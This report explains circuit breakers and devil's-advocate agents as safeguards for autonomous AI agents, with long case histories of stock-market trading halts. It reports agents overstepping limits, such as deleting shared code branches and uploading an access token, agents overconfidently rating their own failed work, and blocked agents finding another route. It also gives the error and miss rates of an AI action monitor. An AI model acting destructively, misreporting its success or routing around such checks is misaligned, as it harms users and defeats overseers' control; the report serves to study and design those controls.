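# Circuit breakers and devil's-advocate agents as safeguards against runaway or overconfident AI decisions

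## What circuit breakers and challenger agents are, and which failures they address

Circuit breakers and challenger agents are safeguards for decisions that machines make with little human supervision. A circuit breaker automatically halts or slows a process when a measured quantity crosses a fixed threshold. A challenger agent is an AI agent assigned to contest a proposal or an emerging consensus among other agents. Both ideas are older than AI. Stock exchanges suspend trading after steep falls, engineers build automatic cut-outs into cloud software, and committees appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a position regardless of their own view. The two safeguards have drawn new interest as companies give AI systems work that runs for hours without a person approving each step.

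An agent here is an AI model running in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Australian government funded and published in August, describes how the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through software tools, observes the outcome, and starts again. Many of these actions have side effects, which are changes in the outside world such as a payment, an e-mail or a deletion. Some side effects are mistakes. Anthropic's engineering article about its programming agent, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, mentions an agent that deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

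### Runaway processes

A runaway process is an automated process that keeps acting, or speeds up, after its actions have stopped serving their purpose. Each action may look perfectly ordinary. An agent that misreads a bank's confirmation as an error, and so pays the same invoice again, is making a normal payment every time. The harm comes from the number of payments, and a short sum gives that number:

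damage = rate of action × (time to detect + time to halt)

If the agent sends ten wrong payments a second, and it takes 30 seconds to detect the fault and 5 more to halt the agent, the company will have made 350 wrong payments.

Engineers who keep large internet services running measure outages in much the same way. *Are your SLOs realistic?* (Sachto, 2022) divides the time during which a service fails its users into time to detect and time to repair. *Shrinking the impact of production incidents using SRE principles* (Taylor, 2019) adds the steepness of the decline, which corresponds to the rate. In the payment example, cutting detection from 30 seconds to 15 reduces the damage to 200 payments, while cutting the halt from 5 seconds to 1 reduces it only to 310. Capping the agent at one payment a second reduces it to 35 even if detection is no faster, so an automatic slowdown also counts as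 a circuit breaker.

Detection is often the largest term, and delays in it are easy to overlook. In Sachto's example, a logging system takes five minutes to take in new data, which delays every alert that depends on it by five minutes. At ten payments a second, 3,000 more payments go through in that time. Sachto adds that automation shortens the repair but does not make it instant, since even an automatic fix needs time to take effect.

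This calculation assumes a steady rate, but a process that speeds up does far more damage in the same time. If the payments start at ten a second and the rate doubles every ten seconds, the system makes about 1,490 payments in 35 seconds, more than half of them in the last ten. The calculation also counts actions, not losses. A bank can probably reverse 350 duplicate payments, whereas a single deletion may destroy a database that has no backup. A breaker that trips only after several bad actions cannot prevent the harm if the first one is irreversible.

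### Overconfidence and false consensus

A process can also go wrong slowly, with plenty of time to stop it, because nothing in it signals doubt. An agent is overconfident when its stated certainty exceeds the share of its answers that are right. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 100 difficult software repairs. Agents attempted each repair, then a second agent running on the same model reviewed the result and estimated the chance that it was correct. The reviewers' average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, when 35% of its repairs were correct, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, when 22% were, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, when 27% were. Newer models have since replaced all three. The estimates for working and failed repairs overlapped almost completely, so a high estimate did not identify the working ones.

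The obvious remedy is to ask several agents and go with the majority. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) provides the mathematical case for this. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's conditions: an odd number of voters choose independently between two options, and all are equally competent and more likely to be right than wrong. Under those conditions, each added pair of voters makes the majority more reliable, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

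If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 68% of the time. That is the sum of the chances that exactly three are right (34.6%), exactly four (25.9%) and all five (7.8%). If the five agents are identical and always err on the same questions, the majority is right only 60% of the time, because the other four votes repeat the first, and a unanimous verdict is no more reliable than a single answer. Voting lowers accuracy if each independent agent is right only 40% of the time, since the majority of five is then right 32% of the time.

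Real groups of agents fall somewhere between independent and identical. According to *Odds Law* (2026), the vote share of *n* voters whose votes have correlation γ fluctuates as much as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent voters. By this measure, a committee of a thousand with a correlation of 0.1 is equivalent to about ten independent voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

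Some errors remain however many agents vote. Suppose one question in five contains a trap, and each agent is right 30% of the time on those questions and 67.5% of the time on the rest. Average accuracy is still 60%. But as the group grows, its majority becomes almost certainly right on the ordinary questions and almost certainly wrong on the traps, so its accuracy levels off at 80%. *Odds Law* proves the general result that the majority of a very large group errs as often as some shared cause makes its members more likely to be wrong than right. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) also finds an error that large committees cannot remove. It adds that when wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it, or the reverse, shared errors can change how many votes a committee should require.

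False consensus occurs when several agents agree on a wrong answer. Reid and colleagues distinguish two causes. Agents may share errors from the outset because they have the same underlying model, training or instructions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) had earlier called this weakness monoculture collapse in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. Agents may also start with different answers and converge through conformity, each adopting the answer others give because they give it. Blind voting, in which agents answer before they see one another's answers, prevents conformity but does not correct errors they all share from the outset. For those errors, Reid and colleagues recommend a mix of models and prompts. They list a devil's advocate among the remedies for conformity.

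### The parts of a circuit breaker

Reid and colleagues define a circuit breaker as an "automated halt" that limits the consequences of a failure once thresholds are crossed. The halt may be local, such as a cap on one agent's rate of action, or may cover everything that shares a medium, as when an exchange pauses a market. A working breaker therefore needs a signal to measure, a threshold, an action to take, and a scope, meaning the set of processes the action affects. It also needs a reset rule for restarting the process, which the definition does not mention. Without a sensible reset rule, a breaker either leaves a healthy process idle or restarts a faulty one immediately.

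Claude Code contains a small breaker with all five parts. A separate model checks the agent's riskier actions before they run and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The signal is the number of blocks, and the thresholds are three in a row or twenty in one session. At either threshold, Anthropic writes, the software stops the agent and calls in a person, or ends the process if there is nobody to ask. The scope is a single session. For the reset, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the session falls back to manual approval, so work resumes as a person allows each action.

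The signal that trips a circuit breaker is probably the hardest part to get right, because it has to change when the process fails and stay steady when it doesn't. For single agents, Reid and colleagues suggest hard limits on the rate of actions, total resource use and the frequency of tool calls, and they call the choice of thresholds "non-trivial". All three quantities rise when an agent runs away, but not when it pays forged invoices at its usual pace. Another possible signal is the agent's own confidence, which Kaddour and colleagues measured at three points during each repair. Confidence fell as the work went on in 71% of the GPT runs and 97% of the Claude runs, but a breaker tied to that fall would stop good and bad work alike. The fall had no significant relation to success in the GPT runs, and in the Claude runs it was somewhat larger when the repair succeeded.

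Unlike a circuit breaker, a kill switch is triggered by a person or a supervising system. One example is the "Big Red Button" that Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends for online services. In the damage sum, a kill switch can shorten the time to halt, but the time to detect still depends on whoever is watching, and people who watch agents all day do it poorly. In a study Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. They were working in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic sells the automatic check, so the size of the gap may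 not carry over to other settings, though the decline over a session seems easier to believe.

The term "circuit breakers" also names a training method with a different purpose. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it begins to produce harmful text. On harmful examples, training pushed the model's internal representations (the numbers it computes on the way to its next word) towards being orthogonal to those of the original model, so that they no longer supported continuing the harmful answer. On harmless examples, training penalised any departure from the original representations, to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. In the 2024 tests, the average success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of general ability, but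 later tests found the method less robust than first reported. The method has no measured threshold and no reset. From here on, "circuit breaker" refers only to the automatic halt.

### False trips and missed trips

A breaker can err by halting a healthy process (a false trip) or leaving a faulty one running (a missed trip). When faults are rare, even an accurate breaker can produce mostly false trips. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is faulty, and a breaker catches 95% of faulty runs while tripping on only 1% of healthy ones. In 100,000 runs, it would trip correctly on 95 of the 100 faulty runs and falsely on 999 of the 99,900 healthy ones, so only about 9% of trips would indicate a real fault. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) similarly argues that because break-ins to computer systems are so rare, the false alarm rate is the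 limiting factor for software that detects them.

Whether 999 false trips are too many depends on how much harm each one does. Here the breaker is worth using if stopping a faulty run prevents more than about ten and a half times the harm caused by a false trip. That threshold is easy to meet when a false trip means a short delay, and much harder when it shuts down a service that thousands of people are using. Operators who find nothing wrong nine times out of ten may also begin to reset the breaker without looking, which the ratio doesn't account for.

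Anthropic has published error rates for Claude Code's two-stage check. The first stage, a fast filter tuned to err towards blocking, stops 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. In the second stage, the same model rechecks each flagged action, this time reasoning before it answers. Together, the two stages stop 0.4% of harmless actions and miss 17% of dangerous ones. The table applies these rates to 100,000 cases, 100 of them dangerous, and shows the results beside those for the invented breaker above.

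| | Dangerous cases stopped | Dangerous cases missed | Harmless cases stopped | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented breaker | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | 93 | 7 | 8,492 | 1% |
| Anthropic's filter and second stage | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |

The second stage removes about 8,000 false stops but lets ten more dangerous actions through. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real dangerous actions, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check. The company could accept many false stops partly because an agent that is refused usually finds another way to do the job.

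At the same false-block rate of 0.4%, three false blocks in a row would occur about once in 16 million tries if they were independent. They are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that has just been blocked often tries something similar, but a threshold of three in a row should still rarely trip on harmless work. A limit of twenty per session is different, because an agent collects twenty false blocks in about 5,000 harmless actions. A long enough session will therefore trip the breaker even if the agent does nothing wrong.

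### The parts of a challenger

Designing a challenger means choosing who fills the role, what information it has, when it speaks and whether it can stop a decision. The first choice includes whether to use a devil's advocate, who argues the opposing case on assignment, or an authentic dissenter, who holds the opposing view. With AI agents, designers must also choose between a copy of the model that made the proposal and a different model. A copy is convenient, but it is likely to share the blind spots that led to any error in the proposal.

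Kaddour and colleagues tested a minimal challenger. It ran on the same model as the agent whose work it reviewed and came in only after the repair was finished. It could read the code but not run or change it, and could only estimate the repair's chance of success. It differed from their ordinary reviewer only in being told to look for bugs before judging. This instruction cut the share of failed repairs given at least a 70% chance of success from 72% to 45%. In one case where the repair failed, the ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line fix and gave it an 85% chance. The challenger traced what happened to the data afterwards, found that a later step would still drop it, and gave the repair a 25% chance.

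Part of the improvement came from lowering every estimate. When most repairs fail, this makes the estimates more accurate but no better at distinguishing good repairs from bad ones. This appears to explain all of GPT-5.2-Codex's improvement, since estimates fell equally for good and bad repairs, and a simple statistical correction of the ordinary reviewer's estimates did better. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further for failed repairs, as they should with a useful critic, but with 100 tasks the difference could be chance. The challenge also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

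The same experiment offers some evidence on false consensus. When agents on all three models predicted success or failure before any work began, they agreed on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those agreements were right. The bug-hunting reviewers agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were right. Per 100 tasks, wrong agreements fell from about 76 to 27, while right ones rose from about 11 to 17. The comparison is imperfect because only the reviewers had seen the finished repairs.

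A challenger can judge better when it sees less. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents that had seen only the task tended to tell future successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviewers that had seen the finished repair, perhaps because a tidy-looking repair is reassuring. The differences could have been due to chance, however. Anthropic came to a similar view from practice. The model that checks Claude Code's actions sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it. Adding the explanations and the results of earlier commands made the check worse at catching dangerous actions.

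That check has no brief to argue the other side, so it is not a devil's advocate. It also differs from the bug-hunting reviewer because it runs before the action and can block it. A challenger that runs after a payment has gone out can only report the mistake, and one that runs in time but cannot block the payment depends on someone else to act on its objection. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that human reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, pause its work or roll back its actions. If a challenger has the same power, however, each of its mistaken objections becomes a false trip.

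## Trading halts on the stock markets of the United States and China

Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since 1988. Each halt leaves a timed public record of prices before and after it, so researchers can at least study whether it helped. But halts are rare, and researchers can't observe how the same day would have gone without one.

### The first rules and the first trip

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. Three months later, a presidential task force reported that the disorder had itself acted as a circuit breaker, and that it would be far better to design halts in advance than to rely on chaos and system failure. The exchanges adopted their first rules in 1988. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a 250-point fall in the Dow stopped trading for one hour,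 and a 400-point fall stopped it for two. The working group consisted of the US exchanges and FINRA, which regulates brokers, with advisers from large trading firms.

The hope was that brokers would use a halt to reach their clients, take new instructions and collect more cash from those who had borrowed to invest. But a halt does not remove people's reasons for selling. *Critical Market Crashes* presents the argument for halts but also reports that France, Switzerland and Israel, which already had strict circuit breakers in 1987, suffered some of the largest cumulative losses.

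The thresholds were fixed numbers of points, so as the market rose, a smaller percentage fall could trigger a halt. In 1988, the 250-point threshold was a fall of 12%. The exchanges shortened the halts to 30 and 60 minutes in 1996 and raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in January 1997, but by that October 350 points was a fall of only 4.54%. The Dow lost that much by 2:36 p.m. on 27 October 1997, triggering the circuit breaker for the first time. Trading resumed at 3:06. The Dow lost another 200 points by 3:30, reaching the second threshold, and because so little of the day remained, the exchanges closed until the next morning.

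Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, in effect judged this a false trip. The market had fallen as far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they saw little evidence that it was running out of buyers. The consensus afterwards was that the thresholds were too low. Some also suspected that how close together they were, and the prospect of an early close, had added to the selling after the first halt. China tried nearly the same percentages 18 years later.

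### The crash of 6 May 2010

In April 1998 the exchanges changed the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%, which the market never reached. It came close on 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% and then recovered within minutes, with no news to explain either movement.

The trouble began in E-mini futures, contracts on the future value of the S&P 500 (an index of 500 large American companies) that trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). In September 2010, the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, which identifies the first step as a large sale when traders were already nervous. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company, which later studies name as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading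 volume, regardless of the price or how quickly this completed the order.

Such a rule assumes that heavy trading means plenty of buyers. But many of the first buyers were high-frequency trading firms, whose programs hold a contract briefly and pass it on. Suppose these firms pass 900 contracts among themselves five times. They add 4,500 contracts to the recorded volume without bringing in a lasting buyer, so the fund's program sells 405 more in the next minute. The CFTC and SEC found that in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency firms actually traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

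Meanwhile, offers to buy E-minis were disappearing. Berman (2010), who worked on the investigation for the SEC, described its findings from the exchange's records in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*. Standing offers to buy covered about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day, fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon and 15,000 at 2:40. Within about four more minutes, they covered roughly 1,000.

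At 2:45:28, after the E-mini had fallen nearly 5% in three and a half minutes, CME's software paused trading in it for five seconds. CME calls this breaker stop logic, and it is meant to interrupt a cascade of stop-loss orders, according to FIA, a futures industry association. These orders are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, so each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. Trading reopened at 1,056.75 and the price rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes, according to CME's testimony to the US Senate (Duffy, 2010). By 2:55 the price was back to its level before the crash.

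### How much credit the pause deserves

CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the recovery. Five seconds is a long time for a trading program, and the company argued that traders used it to enter, change and cancel orders, which brought buyers back. The timing is consistent with this, as is Berman's account that the fund's program sold about half of its contracts after 2:45, while the price was recovering. Since the price began to recover before the fund had finished selling, the change must have been largely on the buyers' side.

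Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, accepted the official explanation of how the crash began. They rejected the US government's later claim that a London trader, Navinder Sarao, had helped cause it with sell orders he never meant to fill, because orders so far from the current price had almost no relation to later price movements. But they questioned what had ended the crash. As it gathered pace, public reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, arrived later and later, presenting old prices as new. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late. The labels first appeared shortly after the CME pause, and the recovery began immediately after they did. Traders who had withdrawn because they could not trust the prices may have returned once they could trust them again.

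Aldrich and colleagues called this idea preliminary and acknowledged that the pause may have been needed before the data could be corrected. Berman's interviews provide some evidence against it. Some firms had noticed the delays, but most of those that normally supply bids and offers took their prices directly from the exchanges and did not regard the public reports as a serious problem. The pause probably helped, but it is impossible to tell how much from a single crash in which two possible remedies came so close together. The market also remained fragile afterwards. FIA reported that the gap between the best bid and the best offer soon returned to normal, but the number of orders behind them stayed much lower than before.

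The pause also applied only to the futures, and the worst falls in individual stocks came after it. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Procter & Gamble was down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next. Trades at a penny happened because some firms kept placeholder bids at absurdly low prices, and sell orders executed against them once the genuine bids were gone.

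Many genuine bids had disappeared because trading firms had their own circuit breakers. The firms told the SEC that they cut back or stopped trading because they had reached limits on losses, risk or positions, or could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Each decision was reasonable for the firm that made it, but together they emptied the market, because the firms stopped at different times and not all sellers stopped with them. A breaker that protects one participant by withdrawing it from the market can therefore make matters worse for those who remain.

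The market-wide circuit breaker never triggered. The Dow's fall was about a percentage point short of the 10% threshold, and the rules did not allow a halt at that threshold after 2:30 p.m., so even a slightly deeper crash at 2:45 would not have halted trading.

### The present US rules

The exchanges responded with one circuit breaker for the whole market and another for single stocks. The market-wide rule, which the SEC approved in 2012, measures how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops trading in all US stocks and stock options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Each of these halts can occur only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

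For single stocks, the SEC first approved a trial rule that paused trading in a stock after its price moved 10% within five minutes. Its replacement, the LULD ("limit up–limit down") Plan, bars exchanges from carrying out trades outside a moving price band centred on the stock's average price over the preceding five minutes. For stocks above $3, the band extends 5% either side for larger companies and some funds, and 10% for the rest. The 5% bands widen to 10% in the last 25 minutes of the day. A large company's stock with an average price of $25 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25 for most of the day.

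When a stock reaches the edge of the band, traders have 15 seconds to prevent a halt. If the best offer to sell has fallen to the lower limit, for instance, they must fill or cancel the orders there. If any remain after that, the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five. The short wait lets a stock recover from a single badly placed order without a halt.

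The two rules catch different failures because they measure price changes from different starting points. A stock that loses 4% every five minutes, with trades spread evenly, stays only about 2% below its recent average, so it could lose nearly 40% in an hour without leaving a 5% band. The market-wide rule would catch a slide like that across the whole market because its starting point is fixed for the day. But it would miss a collapse in one company, and neither rule applies to the orders of individual firms, such as the brokerage Knight Capital, whose software went out of control in August 2012.

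### More than a thousand halts in one morning

The first severe test of the new rules came on Monday, 24 August 2015. By 9:35 a.m., five minutes after the market opened, the S&P 500 fund SPY was 7.8% below Friday's close. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) estimates that the stocks it held had fallen about 8% at current prices. But the official S&P 500 fell by only 5.2%, so the market-wide breaker, which trips at a 7% fall, did not halt trading.

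The fault was in the index that the circuit breaker relied on, which took each company's latest price from its main exchange. By 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), where part of the opening process was manual, had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. For the others the index still used Friday's closing price, even where their shares were already trading lower elsewhere. By the rule's own standard, the breaker should have tripped. The missed halt may have done little harm to the market as a whole, because SPY had climbed back above its opening price by 9:40, before a 15-minute halt would have ended.

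The single-stock breaker, by contrast, halted trading 1,278 times, according to the SEC count reported in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products. Most such products are funds whose shares trade like stocks and should be worth about as much as the assets the fund holds. The 327 products averaged more than three halts each, while 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

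Trading firms keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. This is hard when some of the holdings have no current price, so the late openings probably made things worse. But they don't explain everything, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq stocks also swung wildly, even though all of Nasdaq's stocks had opened on time. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy traced the halts to a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of bids and offers. Funds that normally moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to halt.

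Some of the halts came from a flaw in the breaker. If a security had no trade in its opening auction, the rule centred the first price band halfway between the opening bid and the opening offer. Suppose a fund is worth $25 and opens with a bid of $15 and an offer of $25. The midpoint is $20, and even a 10% band allows trades only from $18 to $22, so the fund can't trade at its proper price. A later review by the exchanges, filed with the SEC, found that the midpoint often gave a skewed starting price and that most halts occurred in securities with no opening trade. The exchanges corrected the rule in July 2016.

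InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes a complaint that the five-minute halts were sometimes too short for the underlying markets to settle, so thinly traded stocks and funds reopened and quickly halted again.

### Four market-wide halts in March 2020

The market-wide breaker finally tripped at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, four times in ten days. Each time, the S&P 500 fell past the 7% threshold but did not reach 13%. The MWCB Working Group's figures show what happened each day.

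| Date in 2020 | Time of trip | Day's lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The mechanics of the halts worked well. The exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Coordination with the futures and options markets was weaker. CME had no automatic feed of the halt signal, so its staff waited for notice on a conference call and halted its futures manually about a minute late, after about 4,400 more contracts had traded. The options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had reached the public record after the halts began.

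It is harder to establish whether the halts calmed trading. The working group concluded that they appeared to have done so without causing harm, because price swings soon subsided after trading resumed. But three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, and the SEC's study of August 2015 found that the first 15 minutes are usually the most volatile part of the day. A 15-minute halt at the opening delays trading until the market would normally have calmed anyway, although many stocks did not start trading on those mornings until after the halt. This objection does not apply to the halt of 18 March, which came at midday, but that is only one case.

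The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' industry body, also judged the breakers favourably. Its study of trades and quotes around the four halts found that stock returns stabilised on average, according to Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022). Both reviews came from the organisations that run the breakers, and neither could show what would have happened on the same days without a halt.

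In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen, an MIT finance professor who studies circuit breakers, says the market showed no obvious signs of dysfunction as it neared the threshold and would probably have been fine without the halts. Bad news had lowered what companies were worth, so prices should have been falling. If Chen is right, all four halts were false trips, even though the breaker followed its rule. A threshold based on price alone cannot distinguish a panic from a sensible response to a pandemic.

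### China's four-day experiment

China introduced its own market-wide breaker on 4 January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the previous year. A 5% fall in its main index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended trading for the day. The index passed both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January, when trading ended for the day within half an hour of the market opening. Both times, the index reached the second threshold less than ten minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule on the evening of 7 January, after four trading days.

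| Rule | Fall that stops trading | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| United States, October 1997 | 4.5%, then about 7.1% | 30 minutes, then 60 minutes |
| United States, 1998 | 10%, 20%, 30% | up to 1 hour, up to 2 hours, rest of the day |
| United States, since 2012 | 7%, 13%, 20% | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, rest of the day |
| China, January 2016 | 5%, 7% | 15 minutes, rest of the day |

*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a 2025 study by Wang, Kim and colleagues, found that the halts on both days failed to steady the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to new information, and contributed to higher volatility and more speculation. Individual investors dominate China's market, so the same rule might not have the same effect among American institutions, although the 1997 halts suggest that the effect could be fairly similar.

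### Why a halt can draw prices towards it

One explanation for why China's circuit breakers tripped is the magnet effect. As prices near the threshold, traders who fear being unable to sell during a halt sell earlier, which makes the halt more likely.

Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the logic in 1994 with traders who choose when to sell. Selling a large holding all at once pushes the price down, so a trader normally spreads the sale over time. Suppose selling the second half of a holding now rather than later costs an extra 30 cents a share, and being stuck with those shares through a halt would cost $3 a share. Selling now is cheaper if the chance of a halt is above 10%. The early sales lower the price, which raises the chance of a halt and leads traders who would lose less from being stuck to sell too. This can happen even if every trader is rational and has learned nothing new about the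 companies.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* by modelling the risk of holding shares while the market is shut. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares can normally limit their losses by selling some as the price falls. They cannot sell during a halt, so they want to hold fewer shares before it begins. Other investors will buy those shares only at a lower price. In the model, a breaker therefore lowers prices and makes them more volatile well before it trips. Volatility and the chance of tripping the breaker both rise steeply near the threshold.

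Another argument for halts is that they may stop a downward spiral in prices. If people sell only because they expect others to sell, prices can keep falling, as deposits do in a bank run. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes circuit breakers as the standard tool against such runs, but a poorly understood one. A breaker may stop one run but also start another, and which effect is larger depends on why people are selling. The review by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy found that most theoretical models weigh against interrupting trade, because prices then cannot reflect all the available information, though in some models price limits do more good than harm.

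### Evidence for and against the magnet effect

Circuit breakers trip too rarely for much statistical work, so Chen and colleagues studied how the market behaves as it nears the threshold. They used records of individual E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, trading increased, large downward movements became more likely, and volatility rose at an accelerating rate. These results match the model.

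It also fits a simpler explanation. The distance to the threshold largely reflects how far prices have already fallen that day, and bad days are volatile with or without a breaker. The acceleration close to the threshold is better evidence because the model specifically predicts it, but the market has rarely come that close. The S&P 500 fell by 6% or more on only five days between the start of the single-stock bands in 2013 and the working group's report in 2021, all in March 2020.

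The MWCB Working Group looked at the same five days and found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. The index fell 6.07% on 11 March before turning back, and 12.18% on 16 March before turning back less than a percentage point from the second halt. These near misses are evidence against a strong magnet effect. The working group also noted that the index fell further after reopening on all four halt days, and inferred that prices were not settling at the threshold. This argument is weaker because a magnet effect would act on prices before the halt, and the 7% breaker cannot trip twice in a day, so the effect would be gone by the time trading resumed. On 16 March the index crossed 7% one second after the opening, which left almost no earlier trading in which to look for the effect.

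In China, Wang and colleagues linked the magnet effect near the thresholds to unequal information among investors and to imbalances between buyers and sellers. In 2016, an SEC advisory subcommittee worried by China's experience suggested raising the first US threshold from 7% to 10%. The one member who later sat on the working group dropped the suggestion after seeing the data from March 2020. The magnet effect seems likely to be real, but its size probably depends on the rule. Five days are too few to rule out a modest effect in the United States.

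If a visible price threshold causes the pull, triggering halts with a different signal might weaken it. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* models a halt triggered by volatility instead of price and finds that it reduces the side effects. Chen similarly recommended that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading. Neither proposal has been tested in conditions like those of March 2020, and a genuine reaction to alarming news could still trigger a volatility breaker.

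### Why the outcomes differed

China's rule differed from the American one in several ways, and the breakers have tripped too few times to separate the effects of these differences statistically. The gap between the thresholds matters even without a magnet effect. Suppose that after a first halt prices move at random, with a standard deviation of 4% over the rest of the day, which is high but plausible in a crisis. The chance of falling a given further distance at some point is then twice the chance of ending the day at least that far down. In China the next threshold was 2 percentage points away, and the market would reach it about 62% of the time. In the United States it is 6 points away, and the market would reach it about 13% of the time. On these assumptions, it is not very surprising that China's market reached the second threshold both times and the American market in none of four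 cases.

The speed is harder to explain by chance. If prices moved randomly, typically by 4% over China's four-hour trading day, they should fall a further 2 points within ten minutes only about once in 70 tries, but they did so on both days. Bad news during the halt and sell orders that built up while trading was stopped could explain some of the speed. But the magnet effect predicts a rush to sell before the market closes, and investors had good reason to hurry when trading resumed only 2 points from the level that would end the day early.

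They had good reason, because a Chinese investor who failed to sell before the 7% threshold had to wait until the next day, exposed to any overnight news, whereas an American investor who misses the 13% threshold waits 15 minutes. An American investor is locked in overnight only if the market falls 20%, which is 13 points beyond the first halt. In the same random model, the market falls those further 13 points about once in 900 tries. Chen added that a threshold should be wider where prices normally swing more, yet China had chosen a tighter one for a more volatile market.

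A short halt suits a failure that passes quickly. In 2010, a five-second halt may have given trading programs enough time to replace their orders. But the repeated five-minute pauses of August 2015 were too short for some funds whose holdings did not yet have reliable prices.

The outcome of a halt also depended on whether linked markets stopped together. In May 2010 the futures paused while stocks kept trading, and in August 2015 funds traded while some of the shares inside them did not. Afterwards the NYSE proposed aligning halts across stocks, exchange-traded products and futures. In March 2020 the main markets stopped within about a minute of one another, and no stock collapsed to a penny as in 2010, though single-stock price bands and a ban on placeholder bids were also in place by then. But a general halt leaves traders no market in which to discover a new price. Since October 2020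 CME has therefore reopened its stock-index futures ten minutes into a 15-minute halt, giving stock traders five minutes of live futures prices before their own market restarts.

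## Knight Capital's runaway orders and the laws that require a way to stop

The exchange-wide halts did not cover the orders of Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, faulty software cost Knight more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The fullest account of that morning is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

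### How the orders ran away

The fault lay in Knight's order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. Knight had updated the router for a new NYSE program for small investors, due to start that day. The new code reused a yes/no setting that had once switched on an older function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function. Power Peg could no longer stop by itself, and it stayed on the servers in that state for seven years.

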